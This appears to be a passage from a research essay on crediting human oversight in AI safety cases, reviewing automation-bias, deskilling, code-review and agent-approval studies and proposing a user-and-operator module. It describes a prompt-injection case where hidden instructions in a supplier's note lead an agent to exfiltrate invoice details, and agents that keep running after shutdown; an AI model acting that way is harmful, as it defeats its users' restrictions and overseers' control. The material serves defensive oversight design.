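In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model from 2025, and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

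The study's counts also make it possible to work out how the doctors did when CORA was wrong:

| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors right before seeing its answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctors right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors were already less accurate on the questions CORA got wrong, and its advice made them even less accurate. As in the conflict tool example, the failures were not independent. Doctor and model were both wrong in 61 of 736 cases, or about 8%, whereas multiplying CORA's error rate by the doctors' unaided error rate gives less than 4%. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the doctors who used it.

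*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3%, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

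Only half the recommendations contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the overall drop. But because no group worked without AI, part of the difference may come from losing good advice, and the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found a much larger effect among 27 radiologists. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, it was 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study doesn't show how radiologists work with a real product.

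Two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, report much smaller numbers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample. They dropped a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a mistake because of the AI in 29. Time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%).

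The 0.2% is low mostly because the model was wrong in only 120 observations. The pathologists adopted its error in 10% of those, and a safety case that counts the pathologist as a safeguard should use that rate.

There is less evidence from ordinary clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the similarity doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught an error.

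Patients also use chatbots before they see a doctor. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Patients would probably do worse than the results for doctors suggest, because they have less medical knowledge to help them reject a wrong answer.

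### Do explanations, sources or training help?

In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Developers often suggest providing explanations with a model's advice so that people can judge it.

Citations had mixed effects in the dermatology study. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each source supported CORA's answer. The table below covers the cases where a change of mind could turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse.

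| Situation | Desirable response | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When sources seemed to support CORA, people used good advice better but were much worse at resisting bad advice. The groups in the bottom row are small, and the supporting sources weren't randomly assigned, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may have come with harder questions. Even so, a developer can't assume that adding citations will help people catch errors.

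Training seems to help people get more from a model. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a research talk, mentions a randomised trial in which an AI literacy course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But the physicians in Pakistan had also taken one, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence that people will notice when the model is wrong.

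### Do people lose the skill they need to step in?

A doctor who has to take over when the AI fails must still be able to do the job without it. A 2025 study in Poland raised doubts about this by following 19 endoscopists, who use a camera to look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots, the share of examinations done without AI in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (*Augmentation or erosion?*). The study compared two periods without assigning anyone to use AI, so other changes between the periods could explain some of the drop.

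In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the same concern in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
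|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced endoscopists improved significantly while they had the AI, but no other change was significant. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial with 795 patients in which the benefit was significant only among experts, so it isn't clear who gains most.

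The Norwegian study found no loss of skill, but it can't rule one out. For the experienced group, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Together the two studies don't settle whether endoscopists lose skill. Because both concern software that detects polyps, they provide little evidence about skills such as writing code or checking a legal argument.

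### Software developers' impressions and METR's measurements

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools such as Cursor Pro, an AI code editor. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster (*IACDM*, 2026).

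METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

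The slowdown METR measured may well be out of date, but the developers' mistaken impressions of their own speed still matter for a safety case. If experienced developers can misjudge whether a tool saves them time, a survey in which staff say they check AI output carefully is poor evidence that they do. METR measured speed, though, and people might judge their own checking more accurately.

### How often do people approve or interrupt agents?

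An AI agent can take actions, such as running code or sending a message, and the person using it becomes its supervisor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%.

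Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions show that users were watching the agent, but not that they would notice a harmful action.

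Approval rates also reveal little about whether users catch harmful requests when those requests are rare. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the approval rate would be only 0.1 percentage points lower if users refused all the harmful requests than if they refused none.

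People supervised AI models less often on harder tasks. On Anthropic's general service for businesses and developers, some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, which limits the damage from a missed error. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed them later.

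Checking every output may not be the best way to supervise an AI model. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check how o4-mini, an OpenAI model, had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistake they expected from the AI. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, and contact with other supervisors. The workshops are useful for designing the supervisor's job, but they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

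### Who reviews the code that AI writes?

In most software companies, a colleague reviews a developer's code change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this safeguard at a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, and the newest model released in that period was Claude Opus 4.6.

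| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes accepted into the product | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers with at least three active months. This increase includes the effects of other changes at the company, and the study's main estimate of AI's contribution is lower, at 1.46 times. The total number of code changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

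Other studies disagree on whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently:

- At He's company, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.
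- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, yet changes from all five were accepted faster.
- In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made together with AI closed without an explicit review.

The decline in attention seems to affect all code. By June 2026, comments per line in the 224 organisations had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

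#### What a flat revert rate can show

Developers sometimes "revert" a change, or undo it after it has gone into the product. At He's company, reverts did not become a larger share of all changes as human review declined. This is good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures, since many broken features would probably have led to more reverts. AI reviewers may even have caught much of what people used to catch.

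It is poor evidence that review still works, because developers revert only the faults they notice. Consider an invented company whose output doubles while its reviewers keep catching the same number of faults:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious fault | 40 | 80 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 20 | 20 |
| Faults that get through | 20 | 60 |
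| Faults that someone later notices and reverts | 10 | 20 |
| Reverts as a share of changes | 1% | 1% |
| Faults left in the product | 10 | 40 |

The revert rate stays the same even though four times as many faults remain each month. In this example, people notice a smaller share of the faults that get through, which could happen if fewer people have read the code. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues found no clear sign of extra repairs within two weeks, but they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

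Data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that by May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. Faros has a commercial interest in such problems, and its figures don't show that AI caused them, but they include the kinds of failure that a revert rate leaves out.

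### Which findings will hold for newer models?

How much CORA's search for sources helps depends heavily on the model. When Chanda and colleagues added it to different models, Gemma 3 gained 8.6 percentage points on a set of dermatology questions and GPT-5 gained only 0.3. The doctors' gain of 12 points with Llama-4 Scout may therefore not apply to other models. METR's slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and Anthropic's approval rates depend partly on one product's default settings.

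People's tendency to accept wrong advice will probably last longer. It appeared with made-up suggestions, pathology software, GPT-4o and Llama 4, and it depends on what people can judge for themselves as well as on the model. A better model could make it worse, as in the hypothetical example of doctors and lesion-detection software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

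People may still be safer with the better model. Suppose a new version of CORA were wrong in 3% of cases instead of 12.5%. If doctors still ended up with the right answer in a third of those cases, CORA and the doctor would both be wrong in 2% of cases, compared with 8% in the study. Even if the doctors never corrected it, the figure would be only 3%. Most of the improvement would come from the model, so a safety case could take very little credit for the doctor.

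Reviewers will also probably remain short of time, because a better model can write more code without making them read any faster. Companies can use AI for more of the checking, as He's company did, but their safety cases then need evidence about both the AI and human reviewers.

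## What would a user and operator module contain?

There appears to be no agreed format for such a module. When Preston and colleagues reviewed the 22 York projects in 2025, they were only beginning to develop a framework for assuring the human side of AI systems. But the regimes described so far contain most of the parts, and two recent works supply others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions people need to oversee an AI system effectively. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends ways to test the people who supervise agents and to limit their workload.

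A module could combine these parts as follows:

| Part | Contents | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| People | Each group whose actions affect safety, with its training and working conditions | Target audience descriptions in British defence |
| Critical tasks | What each group has to do, and the harm if it fails | Task analysis at major hazard sites, the FDA's use-related risk analysis |
| Claims | What has to be true for people to do each task | SESAR's tree of claims, Gaube and colleagues |
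| Evidence | Results of tests with realistic errors | Nuclear simulator tests, medical device tests, Reid and colleagues |
| Assumptions | What people need from the technology, and what the technical modules may expect of people | Kelly's contracts between modules |
| Duties | Whether the developer or the deployer has to prove each claim | The pair of safety cases in the English NHS |
| Monitoring | Measures to track in use, with limits | Reid and colleagues |
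| Reopening events | Changes after which a claim no longer holds | Kelly's contracts, periodic reviews of British nuclear sites |

### People and their critical tasks

A general-purpose model could need entries for five groups. The tasks below are examples.

| Group | Example | Critical task |
|---|---|---|
| Public users | Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine | Check a risky answer with a pharmacist before acting on it |
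| Professional users | A doctor who edits a drafted reply to a patient | Find a dangerous sentence before sending the reply |
| Operators of agents | An engineer who approves a coding agent's actions | Refuse a harmful action before it runs |
| The developer's own reviewers | An auditor who reads the logs of an agent used inside the company | Recognise an attempt to get round a control, and report it |
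| Incident staff | An engineer on call at night | Stop the agents, withdraw their access and repair the damage |

The list should include every task that the safety case relies on for safety. It should also include tasks that the case doesn't rely on but that could end in serious harm. Most things members of the public do with a chatbot are probably tasks the case doesn't rely on.

Incident staff are easy to forget because they rarely act, and their task may be harder than it looks. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down an agent that has launched others, and the others keep running unnoticed. The on-call engineer therefore has to check that every agent has stopped, and the developer has to provide a way to check.

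One person can belong to two groups. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people who use an agent for their own work usually also have to supervise it. An engineer trying to finish a feature by Friday has a reason to approve the agent's next step quickly. A test of people who only review would miss this conflict.

### What has to be true of an overseer

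Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework after a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a record that somebody approved an action is not enough. They list three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test case for these conditions. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying individual invoice entries into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

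| Condition | Claim in this example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | The prompt shows the user's restriction and where the contents of the file came from | A comparison of the prompt with what the decision requires |
| People detect it | The user notices the invoice entries, even at a busy time | Staged errors during ordinary work |
| People interpret it correctly | The user realises that sending them would break the restriction | Questions after the decision |
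| People are able to act | The user has the authority, skill and willingness to refuse | Records of refusals, and interviews about pressure to approve |
| Intervention is feasible | Refusal stops the file from leaving and costs little time | Timed drills |

All five conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, the user would stop the file only 77% of the time (0.95^5).

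These conditions suit a single decision, whereas SESAR's tree also covers teams, staffing and the transition to a new way of working. A module needs both kinds of claim, because a user who can catch the error today may not be able to after the agent has processed all the invoices for a year.

The top claim also has to specify the kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the person or the AI would alone. Each is more demanding than the one before. For example, an engineer who responds well to an alarm may still miss an error that triggers no alarm.

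Oversight can also work at different speeds. In a hospital, a radiologist can correct one report before it does harm, a technician can look for a decline in the AI's accuracy over several weeks, and a compliance officer can order changes when the system breaks a rule. Gaube and colleagues call these real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The module should distinguish them, because a technician who finds a problem after a month may protect future patients but not those the hospital has already treated.

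The framework includes a template for documenting all this, and its authors applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people were officially responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other. This suggests the template is useful for finding gaps, but they did not test whether it helps people catch more errors.

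### Evidence about people

The most direct evidence comes from staged errors. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known bad outputs into the normal stream of work and counting how many of them people catch. They also suggest taking real past cases, finding the right answer with plenty of time and resources, and comparing it with what people decide under normal pressure.

Testing the same staff with no time limit and during an ordinary shift would help to show what to change. If reviewers find 18 of 20 errors with no time limit but only seven of 20 similar errors during a shift, they have the necessary knowledge and need fewer requests. If they find only nine of 20 with no time limit, slowing the agents down won't help much, and the reviewers need better information, training or colleagues with different expertise.

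As with the conflict tool, some of the staged errors should be ones the automatic checks have missed. Reviewers' confidence is poor evidence that they have caught the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people who oversaw a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

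Published research can help a deployer decide what to test, but it can't replace the deployer's own test, because the deployer's staff, agents and deadlines will differ from those studied. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also finds that most work on the subject either measures people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

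Mitchell and colleagues think the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who receive advice to double-check the output but few tools for doing so. They want developers to provide interfaces that help people understand what an agent is doing, and to add deliberate pauses at important points. Deployers would train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and keep up their skills. In a safety case, the division could look like this:

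| Subject | The developer shows | The deployer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | How many errors get past the automatic checks, and of what kinds | Its own use resembles the conditions of those tests |
| Information | The prompt contains what a reviewer needs | Its own software and settings don't hide any of it |
| Time | How long careful decisions took in tests | There are enough staff to take that long |
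| Authority | The stop control works on every agent | Staff can use it without asking a manager |
| Skill | Which errors only an expert would recognise | Staff have that expertise and regularly practise it |

As in the English NHS, each assumption that the developer makes about people should reappear as a claim in the deployer's safety case.

The technical module should state how much human review a given reliability requires, because the deployer can't work this out from an accuracy score alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, which is 96 extra reviews a day for 1,000 daily tasks. One likely reason for such a gap is that some systems are better at flagging the cases they get wrong.

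### Monitoring and reopening the module

Reid and colleagues advise deployers to track how long requests wait once the system is in use, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they refer or overrule one, and what share of staged errors they catch. The deployer should also set a maximum workload. If requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

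*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) shows what a warning sign might look like. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Habituation is a plausible explanation. Improvements in the agents could also raise the approval rate, but the change tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Staged errors would be a good way to test for habituation.

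The module should also specify which events reopen it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers justify how long a safety case remains valid and describe the behaviour that would invalidate it. For claims about people, suitable events would include:

- a new model version, or a change to the prompt or the automatic checks
- new permissions for the agents, such as access to customer data
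- more agents or requests per person
- a change in staffing, training or working hours
- a share of staged errors caught that falls below the claimed rate
- an incident in which somebody approved a harmful action

A new model version doesn't always require repeating all the work. The deployer might start with a short test using staged errors and investigate further only if the result gets worse. Until then, the safety case should take no credit for the affected task.

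### One engineer and 30 coding agents

Suppose a software company has one engineer approve the actions of 30 coding agents. Each agent requests permission 20 times an hour, so the engineer receives 600 requests an hour and has six seconds for each. One request in 1,000 is harmful, for example because it would delete customer data. In an eight-hour day, the engineer receives 4,800 requests, of which 4.8 are harmful on average. All figures in this example are illustrative except the results of named studies.

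The company claims in its safety case that the engineer refuses at least 95% of harmful actions before they run. If this is true, about 0.24 harmful actions a day will get through, or roughly one every four working days.

#### Is six seconds enough?

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, using one of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe.

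| Display | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

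Even the quickest display took 16.3 seconds per request, nearly three times as long as the engineer has. At that rate, the engineer could read about 221 requests an hour and would have to approve the other 379 unread. If the engineer refused 45% of the harmful requests among those 221, as the volunteers did, only 17% of all harmful requests would be stopped.

With the best display, the engineer would be more accurate but could read only 108 requests an hour, and would stop 14% of the harmful ones. A better display therefore makes the outcome slightly worse unless the company also reduces the number of requests.

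The volunteers came from social media and were not necessarily engineers, who might decide faster. But they had only 12 decisions to make, and every other request was unsafe. The engineer makes thousands of decisions a day and may see nothing harmful for hours.

#### How much credit survives?

The company runs its own test. Over two weeks, it adds 60 staged harmful requests to the stream, and the engineer refuses nine of them (15%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as about 8%, at 95% confidence. A cautious safety case would use the lower figure, so the credit would drop from 95% to 8%, and the estimated number of harmful actions that get through would rise from 0.24 to about 4.4 a day.

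#### How many agents can one person supervise?

The time per decision gives a limit on the number of agents:

*agents per person = (3,600 × share of the hour available) ÷ (requests per agent per hour × seconds per decision)*

An engineer who spent the whole hour on approvals could handle at most about 11 agents with the shortest display (3,600 ÷ (20 × 16.3)) and five with the best one. If breaks and other work take up a quarter of the hour, the limits drop to eight and four. The true limits are probably lower still, because a few difficult decisions can take much longer than the median.

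Suppose the company gives each engineer four agents and the best display, so it needs eight engineers. It repeats the test with 100 staged requests, and the engineers refuse 76, about the same share as the volunteers. The company can now claim a refusal rate of at least 68% with 95% confidence. This is a useful safeguard, but about 1.5 harmful actions a day would still get through.

#### Redesigning the work

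Reid and colleagues recommend that automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and that people review those that are irreversible, unusual or affect the outside world. If the rules sent the engineer 5% of requests, the engineer would receive only 30 an hour from all 30 agents, and reviewing them would take about 17 minutes with the best display.

But the rules are now critical too, because the engineer never sees a harmful action that the rules classify as low-risk. If the rules send 90% of the harmful requests to the engineer, and the engineer refuses 68% of those, together they stop 61%. One engineer then achieves nearly as much as eight did before.

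Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, also found in a simulation that sending every action to a human reviewer can be less safe than sending only some. In one version, the reviewer began to tire after 25 reviews. When the system sent all 125 actions for review, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the effect of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the result supports the general idea but not a particular limit.

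The company, rather than each engineer, should set the rules for when agents must ask permission. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 22.4% of software practitioners refused to give agents blanket permission and preferred to be asked every time. If each engineer could choose, some would keep receiving the original large volume of requests.

A stronger redesign lets software block harmful actions without waiting for a person. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that tracks the source of each file's contents. For one agent, the share of unsafe actions that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the company's monitor worked equally well, about 0.6 harmful actions a day would remain.

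| Arrangement | Engineers | Credit for people and sorting rules | Harmful actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 1 | 95% | 0.24 |
| Original arrangement, as tested | 1 | 8% | 4.4 |
| Four agents per engineer, best display | 8 | 68% | 1.5 |
| Rules send 5% of requests to the engineer | 1 | 61% | 1.9 |
| Automatic blocking | 1 | None until tested | 0.6 |

Multiplying the last figure by the engineer's error rate would repeat the mistake made with the conflict tool, because the best display takes its information from the same monitor. If the monitor loses track of where a file came from, it may fail to block the action while the display shows the engineer a reassuring summary.

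None of these arrangements meets the original target. To meet it, the company would have to more than halve the number of harmful actions that get past automatic blocking. The simplest way might be to remove the agents' access to customer data, so that fewer requests could do serious harm.

### Objections to the module

Methods from nuclear power and medicine assume that analysts know who will do the task and with what equipment. Critics could reasonably doubt that these methods work for a general-purpose model.

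#### Users and uses are not fixed

Reid and colleagues explain that traditional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities in advance, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. The usual response is to restrict the agent until its activities can be listed. This works for a hospital that uses a model only to draft replies to patients, but it removes much of the reason for buying a general-purpose agent.

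A deployer could instead have people approve the agent's plans, or treat the agent like an apprentice and extend its duties as evidence accumulates. Reid and colleagues raise both possibilities, but note that nobody can hold an AI to account as they would an employee. Approving plans also creates a new critical task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, an assumption that may be wrong.

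The objection therefore fails for narrow deployments but largely holds for a public chatbot or an agent with many tools. For those, the module can cover a few dangerous uses, such as questions about medicines, but not everything people do with them.

#### Models change faster than trials can be run

A trial with doctors may take a year, and by then the hospital has a different model. Testing with staged errors is much faster. In the redesigned coding example, the engineer handles 240 requests a day. The company could add ten staged errors a day and have 100 results in two working weeks. It could keep using the old model for critical work until then, if the developer still offers it.

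This reply is convincing for workplaces with many similar decisions. It is weaker for rare emergencies, where staged cases are easy to notice because so few real ones occur. It also fails for effects that take months to appear, such as loss of skill or growing trust in the model. For these, the deployer should take credit only for a limited period and keep testing.

#### Nobody can train the public

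Developers writing a module for public users can assume that those users have no training, as device makers do when most buyers will receive none. The obvious test is to give untrained people the real product and observe what they do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a simulation of this kind with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action separately. Others first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

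The people who wrote rules saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for those who judged each action separately. The rules did little to decide in advance which actions to allow, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

So a module for public users is possible, but it will probably support very little credit. Even 60% may be too high for real life, where an agent would presumably overstep far less often. The developer should rely mainly on measures that don't require good judgement from users, such as spending limits and a grace period for undoing deletions.

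#### Developers don't control deployers

A developer that sells access to its model can make safe working conditions part of the contract. For example, it could forbid customers to approve actions in batches, ask for the results of tests with staged errors, and withdraw dangerous features from customers that don't provide those results. This is realistic for a hospital or a bank, but much less so for thousands of small customers, because the developer can't check what each of them does.

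The developer of a model that anyone can download and run may publish advice for deployers, but the developer's safety case should assume that some will ignore it. Any claim that the deployers' staff reduce risk belongs in the deployers' own safety cases.

#### Human checking may be too weak to deserve credit

This is true of the engineer with 30 agents, and may be true wherever an AI acts faster than people can think. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of several interacting models or agents, and suggest that these might also need limits built in before anyone uses them.

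A credit of zero is still useful, because it prevents the rest of the safety case from relying on a person who would rarely prevent the harm. People may deserve credit for other tasks, such as investigating patterns over several weeks or shutting down a service.

Human checking is more promising when people have few decisions to make, enough time and a separate source of information. A pharmacist who compares an AI's suggested dose with the patient's records has all three. So does a manager who reviews independent test results before approving one software release a day. Their employers still have to measure how often they catch errors.

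#### The module may become paperwork or a way to blame users

Habli and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge that these can become a bureaucratic exercise, and that critics see little robust evidence that they are effective for regulation. A module on users and operators could easily become a bureaucratic exercise too. A deployer might list a trained reviewer for every decision without asking whether the reviewer has time to review it.

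*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of "fictional human oversight" and calls for companies to test whether reviewers have the necessary expertise, time, evidence and authority, and whether the organisation protects those who disagree. If a safety case could claim no credit for untested oversight, it would be harder for a company to present a job description as a safeguard. This rule would work best where someone outside the project can see the raw results, since a company could otherwise test reviewers only on obvious errors.

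The risk of blame is harder to remove. Gaube and colleagues warn that an overseer can become a scapegoat for failures by the designers or the organisation. In the coding example, a manager could discipline the engineer for the poor test result, even though nobody could read 600 requests an hour. Engineers who expect this will try to spot the staged errors instead of the real ones, or refuse every request when they suspect a test.

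The module can reduce this risk by making a named manager responsible for each working condition, including the number of agents per person. The company should also treat a missed staged error as a fault in the arrangement unless there is evidence of misconduct. This could work in a company where staff already feel safe reporting mistakes. Elsewhere, a written module won't protect the engineer and could become evidence against them.
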